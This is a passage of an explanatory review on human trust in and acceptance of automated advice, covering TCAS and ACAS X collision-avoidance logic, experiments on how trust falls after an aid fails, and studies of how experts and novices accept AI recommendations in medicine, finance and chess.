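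Some crews tried to obey a command but misunderstood it. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant to climb or descend more slowly, but the wording didn't specify whether to increase or reduce the speed. Learmount reports that the pilot of a climbing Airbus A319 responded to it by climbing much faster, which led to a near-collision. Drozdowski writes in a EUROCONTROL bulletin that monitoring had found as many as 23 incorrect responses to this command in a year.

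Version 7.1 of TCAS, which Europe began to introduce in March 2012, replaced the earlier command with "Level off, level off". In comments published by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, Boeing objected that the change was expensive and could cause needlessly aggressive manoeuvres. EUROCONTROL later found that some pilots did overreact to the new command, which gives the second objection some support, but the new wording is much harder to misread.

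The other change dealt with crews who go the wrong way. The version on both aircraft at Überlingen could already reverse a command, for example from "descend" to "climb, climb now", but only under strict conditions. One was that the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing stayed too close in height as they descended, so TCAS did not reverse the command. The BFU explains that the conditions were meant to prevent frequent reversals and so keep TCAS trustworthy. They also limited what TCAS could do for a crew that had trusted it.

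EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) lists flaws in the reversal logic among the problems the new version addressed. The new version can recognise that one aircraft isn't complying and reverse the command to the other. Lincoln Laboratory (2018), an American research centre, evaluated both changes in more than eight million simulated encounters. In some, a pilot ignored the command. In others, both pilots obeyed, to check that the new logic did no harm. Reversals can still go wrong if the crew that had been disobeying starts to comply just as the other crew's command is reversed.

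### Commands chosen by their expected cost

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, chooses commands by optimisation. Its designers assign penalties to a collision, to issuing a command, and to strengthening or reversing one. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach, calculating the expected cost of every possible command in every situation:

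J(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min J(s′, a′)

Here s is the situation, including the difference in height, both vertical speeds, the time left and the current command. The action a is a command or no command, and C is its immediate cost. P is the probability that the situation becomes s′ a second later, and the last term is the cost of the best choice from s′. The calculation allows for pilots who respond late or not at all. The results go into a large table before the flight, and the aircraft's computer looks up the action with the lowest cost as the encounter develops.

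A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the penalties work. A collision costs 10,000 and issuing a command costs 10.

| Time left | No command yet | Command a climb |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 0.05% risk: cost 5 | 0.01% risk: cost 1 + 10 = 11 |
| 35 seconds | 0.4% risk: cost 40 | 0.02% risk: cost 2 + 10 = 12 |

The system waits at 45 seconds and commands a climb at 35. If pilots complain about unnecessary commands, the designers can raise the penalty for issuing one from 10 to 50. The total penalty for commanding a climb at 35 seconds would then be 52, so the system would wait longer.

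Designers adjusted ACAS X to make it acceptable to pilots by discouraging commands in routine traffic and commands that change direction or send one aircraft through the other's height. Each adjustment gives up a little theoretical safety. That can be worthwhile if crews obey the remaining commands more often, but a simulation can show this only if it models pilots' responses correctly. The radar results suggest that a model in which every pilot responds after five seconds would be far too optimistic.

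ACAS X is not yet used everywhere. When EUROCONTROL published its guide to collision-avoidance systems, no version of ACAS X was approved for use in European airspace. The ALERT Act, a 2026 U.S. bill, includes provisions on two versions, according to AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act* (2026).

### Obeying without judging

Operators can judge a proposal by its outcome only if they can tell whether it solves the problem. A pilot with 35 seconds left can't, because the outcome also depends on the other crew, and she doesn't know what they will do or what command, if any, they have received. In the radar study, both aircraft received a command in only 172 of 1,084 encounters, but a crew can't reliably tell whether it is in one of them. The BFU concluded that the pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS does.

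Acceptance therefore has to be built beforehand, through testing and certification that show the commands are sound, a rule that settles who has priority, and training that makes the response automatic. The Boeing's pilots had practised TCAS commands in a simulator, and the pilot at the controls reacted within about two seconds while his colleague was away from his seat. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a course but had never practised in a simulator. Two crews are too few to show much about training, but Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, also found that a training programme was effective, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Pilots in that study fully complied in 68% of runs.

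These compliance rates aren't comparable with the acceptance rates from air traffic control experiments, which count a controller as accepting advice when she clicks "accept". A pilot may agree with a command and still count as non-compliant because she pulled too gently on the controls. Pilots also sometimes follow commands they disagree with, because the rule requires it.

Giving crews more time before a command comes can reduce the conflict between judging and obeying. Morast (2026), in *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, advocates combining TCAS with ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. AVweb reported a statement by the head of the pilots' union that, after the 2025 collision near Washington's Reagan airport, American investigators found ADS-B In would have given the airliner's crew about a minute to identify the other aircraft instead of 19 seconds.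 More time should help crews avoid needing a command, but it could also mean they already have their own plan when one arrives, as the Tupolev's crew did.

Manufacturers can also automate the response. Airbus offers a function that helps crews follow TCAS commands through the autopilot, which should prevent slow and weak responses. In Pritchett and Fleming's study, an automatic mode increased full compliance overall, but pilots complied for a much smaller share of the time when the command was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

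## Experiments in which the aid visibly fails

Nearly all the advice in the earlier experiments worked. Every MUFASA advisory resolved its conflict, and the simulated bulk carrier always missed the container ship. Those studies can show whether people accept unfamiliar advice, but not how they react after advice fails. Laboratory researchers have studied this since the early 1990s by making an aid fail in front of the person using it. Most of their participants were students or online volunteers, so the experiments are better evidence of how trust changes than of how much a professional's trust would change.

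### A pump that disobeys

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes an experiment, published by John Lee and Neville Moray in 1992, in which participants ran a simulated juice pasteurisation plant. They controlled two pumps and a heater, and could run each by hand or leave it on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten for training, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial.

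The first pump fault came on trial 26 and the second on trial 40. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) also report, in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, that one fault lasted a single trial and that on another day the pump failed on every trial. Nobody explained the faults to participants, who could judge them only from the plant's behaviour.

Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply when it failed. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, his dissertation on the same plant, reports that the effect of a fault was spread over several trials. Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings, which Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce. With the coefficients multiplied out, it is:

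trust now = 0.570 × previous trust + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × previous performance − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × previous fault

Performance is the plant's output as a percentage of the best possible output. A fault is a gap between what the operator sets and what the pump delivers. Faults are coded from 1 (a 15% error) to 4 (a 35% error). With a code 4 fault, a pump set to 14 might deliver about 9 or about 19.

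Suppose the plant has been running at 70% performance for a long time, which gives a steady trust of 8.0. The pump then has a code 4 fault for one trial, and performance drops to 50% before returning to normal.

| Trial | Performance | Fault | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 70 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Fault | 50 | 4 | 3.8 |
| One trial later | 70 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Two trials later | 70 | 0 | 7.4 |
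| Three trials later | 70 | 0 | 7.7 |

On the fault trial, the sum is 0.570 × 8.0 + 0.062 × 50 − 0.013 × 70 − 0.740 × 4, or about 3.8. If the fault does not recur, trust regains most of the loss on the next trial, because of the 0.296 term, and then recovers a little under half of the remaining loss on each later trial. If the fault continued and performance stayed at 50%, trust would fall from 3.8 to 2.8, then 2.3, and settle near 1.6, so about two-thirds of the total loss would come on the first trial.

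The fault has its own term in the equation, separate from performance. If the operator kept output at 70% by hand, a code 4 fault would still lower trust by three points, as much as a 48-point drop in performance would. This is evidence that operators' trust does not depend only on the plant's output.

At a steady 100% performance, the equation predicts trust of 11.4 on a scale that ends at 10. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) notes that predictions from this kind of model must be cut off at the ends of the scale, and reports better predictions from a model in which trust stabilizes with experience.

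Applying the numbers to another job is also risky. Raeth and Reising used the equation to simulate a fighter pilot's trust, updating it every 12 seconds, while Lee and Moray's trials lasted six minutes. A recovery that takes three trials would therefore last 18 minutes in the plant but 36 seconds in the cockpit. Raeth and Reising acknowledged the mismatch, and nobody had measured whether a pilot's trust recovers that fast.

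### From trust to the switch

In Lee's later experiments, whether people used the automatic controllers depended on their trust in the controllers minus their confidence in their own manual control. For example, an operator who rates her trust in the pump's automatic controller at 6 and her own skill at 8 will tend to run the pump by hand, while one with the same trust who rates his skill at 4 will tend to leave it on automatic.

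A model with trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. Patton and Wickens's review found only a weak correlation between trust and dependence across people, but Lee followed the same people over time and allowed for their differences, which may explain the apparent conflict. As Raeth and Reising give it, the model also includes how much a person used the automation on the previous trial. People often carry on as before, so some of the good fit may have little to do with trust.

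Lee also found that operators checked automation more often when they didn't trust it. Checking can be a sensible response to a fault because it shows them whether the pump is working again. Switching the automation off protects the plant but gives them no new evidence. Victor Riley, whose experiments Raeth and Reising drew on, suggested that a pilot who can do the job by hand will switch a failed aid off quickly and back on more slowly. Reliance could then stay low after trust has begun to recover.

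### Why one error outweighs one success

Lee and Moray's participants saw very few faults. To study what happens when errors are common, Yang and colleagues gave 75 adults (average age 23) a memory test with an automated aid. In each of 40 trials, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, saw the aid's recommendation and made a final choice. They then learned whether their final choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

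| First answer | Aid | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

An error lowered trust roughly three times as much as a success raised it. Other researchers build this difference into their models. For example, *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) uses a model that switches between several linear equations, so trust can respond differently to good and bad performance.

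It is tempting to conclude that people are unfair to machines, but simple counting produces a similar difference. Suppose an aid has been right 8 times out of 10. Another success raises its record from 80% to 82%, while an error lowers it to 73%, a change four times as large. Someone who just kept score would look as if she overreacted to errors. (A trust rating isn't an estimate of accuracy, so the comparison is rough.)

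Counting may also explain why the timing of an error matters. If the aid had been right 80 times out of 100, the same error would lower its success rate by less than one percentage point. Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which early mistakes made people sceptical of later advice. An operator who gets her first bad advisory on day two has much less reason to call it an exception than one who gets it in the second year.

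Counting doesn't explain every result in the table, though. When participants had been right at first, a bad recommendation led to a drop of 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong and 3.7 if they stuck with the right one (p = .01), even though the aid had made the same kind of mistake both times. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because participants partly forgave an error that did no harm.

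This finding partly supports outcome-based acceptance. If only the outcome had mattered, an error that the participant caught should not have reduced trust, but it reduced trust three times as much as an ordinary success raised it.

### Mistakes that a person wouldn't make

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested whether operators' reactions to an aid's failure depend on how easy the task looks. In *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust in automated aids*, participants searched for targets with an automated aid. In the first study, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it made errors either on difficult trials only or on both difficult and easy trials, and the errors on easy trials were either misses or false alarms.

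People who had seen the aid get easy trials wrong trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. They also performed worse overall. The aid's misses and false alarms had similar effects.

The participants seem to have reasoned that an aid that fails on easy cases must also fail on hard ones. This is a reasonable guess about a human colleague, because people mostly find the same things hard, but it's much less reliable for software. A conflict solver might handle twelve aircraft well and then propose a pointless turn when there are only two, because one has an out-of-date flight plan. Any controller would spot that mistake, but it would be weak evidence of how the solver will handle the next case with twelve aircraft, where she could use the help.

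Yang and colleagues' results are weak evidence for the same pattern. Participants who had first chosen the right picture lost 5.0 points of trust when the aid led them to a wrong final answer, compared with 4.2 for those who had been wrong from the start (p = .07). Those who first chose correctly presumably found the trial fairly easy. But their extra loss of trust may have come from giving up a correct answer, which isn't quite the same as seeing a machine fail at something easy.

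### Telling people why the aid might err

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) tested whether an explanation could prevent this loss of trust. In the three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, American students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. At first they assumed their automated aid was trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had told them why it might err, for instance that shading from a tree can look like a person.

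One plausible reason is that the explanation limited the doubt. Suppose a conflict solver gives a bad turn to an aircraft that is climbing, in strong wind, near the edge of the sector. The controller doesn't know which of the three caused the error. If each applies to 20% of aircraft, independently of the others, the share with at least one is:

1 − 0.8³ = 0.49

A single error has now made her doubt the advice for about half of her traffic. If the display shows that the solver used an old wind forecast, she needs to check the advice only for the 20% of traffic in strong wind. Without an explanation, she could still work out from later errors which advice to doubt, but she would need several, and good software may produce only one a month.

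In the same example, a wrong explanation can do harm. If the display gives wind as the cause when the real cause was the climb, the controller stops checking climbing aircraft in light wind. These make up 16% of her traffic (0.2 × 0.8), and all of them are at risk.

Dzindolet and colleagues also found that knowing why the aid might err raised people's trust in it and reliance on it, even when the aid didn't deserve them. An explanation about shading gives people a cause for each mistake but not the frequency of mistakes. The same explanation could accompany an aid that mistakes a shadow for a soldier once in 50 slides or one that does so on every third slide, and it would lead people to trust the second more than they should.

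### A Mars landing with an AI that was right 60% of the time

Another approach is to show people the situation that the AI is judging without explaining its reasoning. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), online volunteers played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and had to decide whether to land a probe along a proposed path or abort.

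All participants saw six charts about the path, covering things like heating and speed. About a third saw nothing else. The others first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms and the required entry angle, and some of them also had to answer questions about this information. Ten times, each participant made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision.

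In the first phase, with 90 participants, the AI was always right. In the second phase, with another 90, it was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather. The participants didn't know this and could discover the pattern only by watching the weather.

They did agree less with wrong advice when they had seen more of the context. Their final agreement with it fell towards 40% as the information increased, and the effect of context was clearly significant (p = .0006). Agreement with correct advice tended to rise towards 100%. Someone who followed all the advice would have made the right decision 60% of the time. Someone who reached those two levels would have been right 84% of the time:

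0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84

This is a better result than a change in overall acceptance, because people became choosier. But even with the full context, they accepted about two in five wrong recommendations. The information also took more effort to use, which would matter more in a control room than in an experiment with no time limit.

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that context improved people's understanding of where the AI fails. A simpler explanation is that the context helped them judge the landing for themselves. A commander who has seen a dust storm over the landing site can reject the AI's advice to "execute" without knowing anything about the AI's weaknesses. To test between these explanations, researchers could give participants a few final trials with only a weather report and the AI's advice, and ask how likely the advice is to be right.

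The ratings don't support the abstract's further claim that the method accurately calibrated trust. Trust in the AI's capabilities didn't differ significantly between people who had seen more context and people who had seen less (p = .48). An overall trust score also can't show whether people had learned when to doubt the AI.

### How far doubt travels

If an unexplained error makes people doubt an aid in other cases, they should also doubt it on unrelated tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested this with 240 online participants and a simulated AI assistant. The assistant was 30% accurate at checking grammar, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task in varying order. In each trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or leave it to the AI,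 saw the correct answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

People carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated it at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. If one person finished the first task thinking the AI was right 40% of the time and another thought 80%, their ratings at the start of an unrelated task would be about 12 points apart, before seeing how it did there.

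Doubt about one function does spread to others, but only about a third of the difference carried over. Good impressions spread in the same way. Some carry-over is reasonable, because the same company presumably built all the functions, although Biswas and colleagues treat a full reset as the rational benchmark.

Within a task, people changed their minds too slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared them with a Bayesian, someone who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires:

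change in belief = (result − current belief) / (n + t)

The result is 100 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, t is the number of answers seen so far in the task, and n is the number of earlier answers the person's starting belief is worth. Someone who starts at 70%, with a belief worth nine answers, should drop by 70/10, or 7 points, after an error on the first trial. Participants moved about half as far as they should have, so this person would typically drop by 3 to 4 points.

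That is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust collapses after one mistake. The difference may come partly from the questions asked. Biswas and colleagues asked for the chance that the next answer would be right, which encourages people to count right and wrong answers, while Lee and Moray's participants rated faith and dependability as well as trust. Participants in the 2026 experiment also saw the correct answer every time, so they knew exactly what the AI had got right and wrong, whereas an operator may learn only that something went badly.

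Trust can recover without any explanation, which also counts against the idea that doubt spreads because the cause is unknown. Nobody told Lee and Moray's participants why the pump had failed, yet in their equation most of the lost trust returns within one normal trial. Participants could see the same pump working again under nearly the same conditions, which may have made an explanation unnecessary. A controller whose adviser failed in an unusual traffic pattern might wait months to see that pattern again.

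Replications give another reason for caution about the plant experiments. *Trust in automation. Part II*, a 1996 study by Muir and Moray with a similar plant, concluded that people based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and that trust begins as faith and later comes to rest on dependability and predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the experiment with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that faith was not the best predictor of trust. Their result challenges the order in which trust develops, but not the finding that faults reduce trust.

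### A faulty tool or a difficult teammate

How people respond to a failure may depend on how they think of the AI. In *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) propose that people see an AI either as an advanced tool or as something like a human colleague. Those who see it as a tool expect it to work almost perfectly, so even occasional failures damage their trust. But they also treat the problem as technical, so evidence about how the tool weighs its information can settle a disagreement.

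When people see an aid as a teammate rather than a tool, they also care about its intentions and its place in the team. They may see its disagreement as a lack of support or an attempt to take over. A message such as "I weighted wind speed more heavily than you did" could therefore help people understand a tool but irritate them when it comes from a teammate that has just been wrong, because it can sound like an excuse.

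In an experiment by Matthews and colleagues, participants judged whether scenes in a simulated city contained a threat, and a robot partner disagreed with them most of the time. Some could question the robot and hear its justification, and in one condition they also heard its "inner speech", a running account of how it reached its view. Others got only a single message about how it worked or a statement that it meant well. The fuller dialogue reduced both trust and willingness to compromise, though the researchers had expected it to increase them.

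They suggest that the talking made the robot seem like an obstructive colleague, while people who received the simpler messages could treat it as a fallible tool. That would explain the result, but they proposed it only after seeing the data. The robot also disagreed with people rather than failing outright. Studies of cooperative physical robots have found positive effects of inner speech. Matthews and colleagues call their theory preliminary, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

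The distinction is still useful for control rooms. The British controller who became more negative each time an agent planned too late may have been noting a defect or losing patience with a colleague who didn't learn. A controller who saw a defect would want to know when the agent plans late, but a technical reason might not be enough for one who saw a colleague failing to learn. Matthews and colleagues also cite an air traffic control simulation in which people were more likely to accept recommendations from agents that seemed more human and had a lower rank, so controllers may accept advice more readily from a tactful junior assistant than from an authoritative one.

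If information is what restores trust, an apology should work less well than an explanation, because it gives the operator no information about which cases the fault affects. In *Three strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), people worked with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes and then apologised, explained itself, promised to do better or denied responsibility. Denials worked worst. The other three responses had similar effects over repeated mistakes, and none of the four fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy.

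This counts against the idea that people lose trust simply because they lack an explanation. When a robot explains a mistake and then repeats it, people can see that the explanation didn't fix anything. To limit their doubt, an explanation must also help them predict the next error, and people can't work out from "my sensor misread the label" which labels to check.

To test directly whether unexplained failures make operators doubt an aid's other advice, researchers could give operators an aid that fails only for climbing aircraft. After the first failure, one group would get no explanation, another would get an apology, a third would get a general reason, and a fourth would learn that the fault affects climbing aircraft and how often it occurs. Researchers would then count how often each group accepts good and bad advice, separately for climbing and level aircraft. If unexplained failures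 have this effect, the first three groups should reject more good advice about level aircraft than the fourth. If those groups don't reject more, the cause of an error matters less to operators than the fact that it happened.

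## Whether expertise helps people judge advice

Most people in the failure experiments could tell that an aid was wrong only after seeing what happened next. Experts may notice sooner, because they can compare the advice with their own answer and know how to check it. They are also more confident in their own answer, which could lead them to reject better advice. Experienced Swedish controllers accepted more advice than trainees did, but none of the advice was bad, so accepting it took little judgement. The experiments that separate these effects were done outside control rooms, with online volunteers, doctors and chess players.

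### People who rate themselves as experts

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied an AI adviser that sometimes gives no advice. They analysed the decisions of 455 online participants, who each answered eight questions about personal finance, such as how to invest retirement savings at age 30. Every question had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

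The "experts" were the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest. Their average confidence in their first answers was 73 out of 100, compared with 52 for everyone else. But about 73% of the experts' first answers were good, compared with 70% of the others', so the experiment compares groups that differed much more in confidence than in skill.

In the first phase, participants answered six questions. One group got AI advice on all of them. The other group got advice on all but two, which were chosen at random, and the researchers had told this group that the AI would advise only when its input was highly valuable. In the second phase, both groups answered two more questions, and the AI always recommended a good option that the participant hadn't picked. The table covers the second phase.

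| | Accepted the advice | Good first answers | Good final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, constant advice | 38.2% | 65% | 78% |
| Experts, occasional silence | 53.3% | 71% | 87% |
| Others, constant advice | 73.4% | 61% | 90% |
| Others, occasional silence | 68.1% | 60% | 85% |

Occasional silence was associated with acceptance that was 15 points higher among experts and 5 points lower among the others. The effect among the others was not significant, but the difference between the two effects was (p = .016).

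With constant advice, the people who thought they knew less gave better final answers than the self-rated experts, because they more readily accepted the AI's advice, which was always good. Resisting the advice did not always hurt the experts. About two-thirds of their first answers were already good, and an expert who kept one of those lost nothing, like a controller who turns an aircraft left when the software advises right and either turn would work. The experiment can't show whether the experts' resistance would have protected them from bad advice, because the AI never gave any.

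In the first phase, participants with constant advice met about three disagreements on average, and the others about one, so the disagreements might have irritated the experts with constant advice. But among these 55 experts, Wolczynski and colleagues found no relationship between the number of disagreements an expert had met and later acceptance (p = .95). Acceptance had fallen further among those who had met fewer disagreements.

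This counts against irritation as the explanation, but 55 people are too few to rule it out. Within the margin of error, each extra disagreement could have cut the odds of acceptance by up to about 40% or raised them by up to about 65%. A cut of about 26% per disagreement would produce the whole gap between the two groups of experts.

The researchers prefer another explanation, which is that weighing advice is tiring and confident people do more of it. Experts did report less mental effort when the AI was sometimes silent (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6). But the researchers estimate that this difference in effort accounts for only 2.3 of the 15 points, so most of the effect remains unexplained. If the effect holds for professionals at all, the most confident train dispatchers might be the first to stop using a tool that gives them new recommendations every minute.

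### Keeping the first answer

*Beyond AI advice* compared two ways of combining a person with an AI, using more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and judging hotel reviews. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, the person and the AI answer separately. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated the alternative method by pairing people's unaided answers.

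When the AI's answer differed from theirs, people given advice mostly kept their first judgement, switching to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. The tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong.

Every task had two possible answers, so in a disagreement either the person or the AI had to be right. In 100 typical cases, the AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21, and disagreed and was wrong in 13. Here is how many of those 34 disagreements end correctly under different rules:

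| Rule for disagreements | AI right (21 cases) | AI wrong (13 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person always keeps the first answer | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Person sees the advice and decides | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Second person breaks the tie | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| Always follow the AI | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The independent method was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. (The table's difference is a little smaller because it uses rounded averages.) Judging by the averages in the last row, though, simply following the AI would have settled the disagreements just as well, without taking up a second person's time. The case for a tiebreaker is stronger in the datasets where people with advice already outperformed the AI alone, because the independent method did better still.

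It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. A controller with 15 seconds to answer an advisory can't wait for a second person, but a grid operator checking the next day's plans might have time to.

The tiebreakers did no better than chance when the AI was wrong, probably because the cases that mislead software often mislead people too. People don't seem to account for this overlap. In a November 2025 interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher described experiments in which people treated an AI's reading of a chest X-ray as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. Experts may therefore overestimate how much the software's agreement confirms their own judgment.

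To separate good judgement of advice from mere willingness to take it, the researchers used signal detection theory. Its measure of discrimination is:

d′ = z(share of correct advice adopted) − z(share of wrong advice adopted)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who adopts correct and wrong advice equally often scores 0, whatever the overall rate, while someone who adopts 84% of correct advice and 16% of wrong advice scores about 2. The average rates of 34% for correct advice and 20% for wrong advice give −0.41 + 0.84, or about 0.4, which is poor.

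In five of the datasets, the same people had worked with and without advice, so the researchers could group them by how accurate they were without it. The stronger performers remained more accurate with advice. But the researchers found no systematic difference between strong and weak performers in how well they told correct advice from wrong advice, or in how readily they accepted advice.

### Doctors facing right and wrong advice

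*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), a study of professionals, gives a more favourable picture of expertise. Three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents diagnosed 100 images of the ear. Three months later, they diagnosed the same images again with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. The AI diagnosed 95 of the 100 correctly.

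The last two columns of the table cover only cases in which the AI contradicted a doctor's earlier diagnosis. They contain ranges because there were three possible diagnoses, so when a doctor rejected the advice and was still wrong, the AI could have been right or wrong, and the published totals don't show which.

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
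|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 76–79% | 2 of 13–15 |
| Senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 90–94% | 5 of 19–25 |
| Junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 82–85% | 9 of 17–25 |

The professors were the best at refusing wrong advice, and the junior residents were the worst. But the professors also refused more correct advice than either group of residents, and they were less accurate overall than the senior residents (p = .03). When an AI is right 95% of the time, refusing correct advice lowers accuracy more than accepting wrong advice does, because there is much more correct advice to refuse. All three groups would have been more accurate if they had always followed the AI.

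The discrimination score is roughly 1.8 for the professors, 2.2 for the senior residents and 1.1 for the junior residents. So the professors weren't clearly worse than the senior residents at telling good advice from bad, but they were less willing to accept advice.

I wouldn't lean hard on the exact numbers, a cautious reader might say, and the design gives good reason for that.

All the wrong advice concerned the same five images, and only three professors took part. In 33 cases, doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI had supported, so some changes of diagnosis had nothing to do with the AI. Doctors spent a median of three seconds on each image, which left little time for checking. The instructors whose grades for Britain's air traffic agents were fairly consistent had half an hour for each run.

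Experience only partly protects people when advice is often wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The supposed AI was right about the first ten mammograms, which built up trust, and wrong about 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

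The evidence that experience makes people stubborn is less consistent. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a wrong diagnosis after a correct AI suggestion (p = .042). But in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors with at least 11 years' experience scored lower than medical students on an index of clinging to their own wrong diagnoses (0.68 versus 1.1). They also scored lower on an index of being misled by the AI (0.9 versus 1.4).

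Intensive care is more like a control room, because a bad decision can do harm within the hour. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. The doctors chose drug doses for patients with sepsis, saw what they took to be an AI's recommendation, and said whether they would stop it if a machine were about to carry it out. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

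Eye-tracking of half the doctors showed that they looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but didn't go back to the patient's chart or monitor any more often. They seem to have judged the advice by comparing it with the dose they already had in mind instead of investigating it. That worked because the unsafe doses were extreme. A dose that was wrong for a subtler reason might have seemed close enough to their own to accept.

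Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. If asking for help counts as catching the error, the juniors caught 94% of unsafe recommendations and the seniors 91%, which is no real difference. Knowing when to ask made up for much of the juniors' lack of expertise, at least when someone was available to help and there was no time pressure.

### Playing on from a borrowed move

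An operator who accepts advice also has to work out what to do next. Chess is convenient for studying this because software can identify the best move and measure the quality of every move that follows. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment with about 300 players from 55 countries. The players included amateurs and 36 holders of master titles. In some games, the software showed them the best move at critical moments. In others, it only warned them that the moment was critical, and in the rest they had no help.

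Seeing the best move improved the immediate decision most, but players made more mistakes and took longer to decide in the moves that followed. A warning improved the immediate decision less, but players played better afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none, even counting the later mistakes.

One explanation is laziness, which one player admitted to. The other is that a player who takes a suggested move hasn't done the thinking behind it. A player who finds a strong move herself has usually worked out the next few moves too, but if the move was suggested to her, she has to start working them out in a position she would never have reached on her own.

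Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, came close to isolating the second explanation. Their 20 players took over chess games just after a move had been made for them, so they had no chance to be lazy about choosing it. The move was sometimes the best one according to a chess engine, which assumes perfect play from then on, and sometimes the one that a model of human play predicted would work best for someone of that player's strength.

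Whether advice is good can depend on the skill of the person following it. In an invented example, an engine recommends a move that wins if the player then finds three more precise moves, and otherwise loses. A strong player who finds each one 95% of the time wins 86% of such games (0.95³), while a weaker player who finds each one 70% of the time wins 34%. If a plainer move wins 60% of the time for both, only the stronger player benefits from following the engine's advice.

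Over 600 games, players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the move chosen for people like them than after the engine's move (p < .001). In the weakest group, the difference in win rate was more than 35 percentage points. Players rated above 2000 did equally well after either move. But the researchers had picked positions where they expected a large difference. At random positions in their simulations, the difference was just over 2 points for weak players and about 0.3 for strong ones.

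This gives operators a good reason to refuse a solution that is better in theory. A controller may know how to finish her usual solution but not one suggested to her. The comparison with chess is limited because a chess opponent tries to exploit misunderstandings and the pilots of other aircraft don't.

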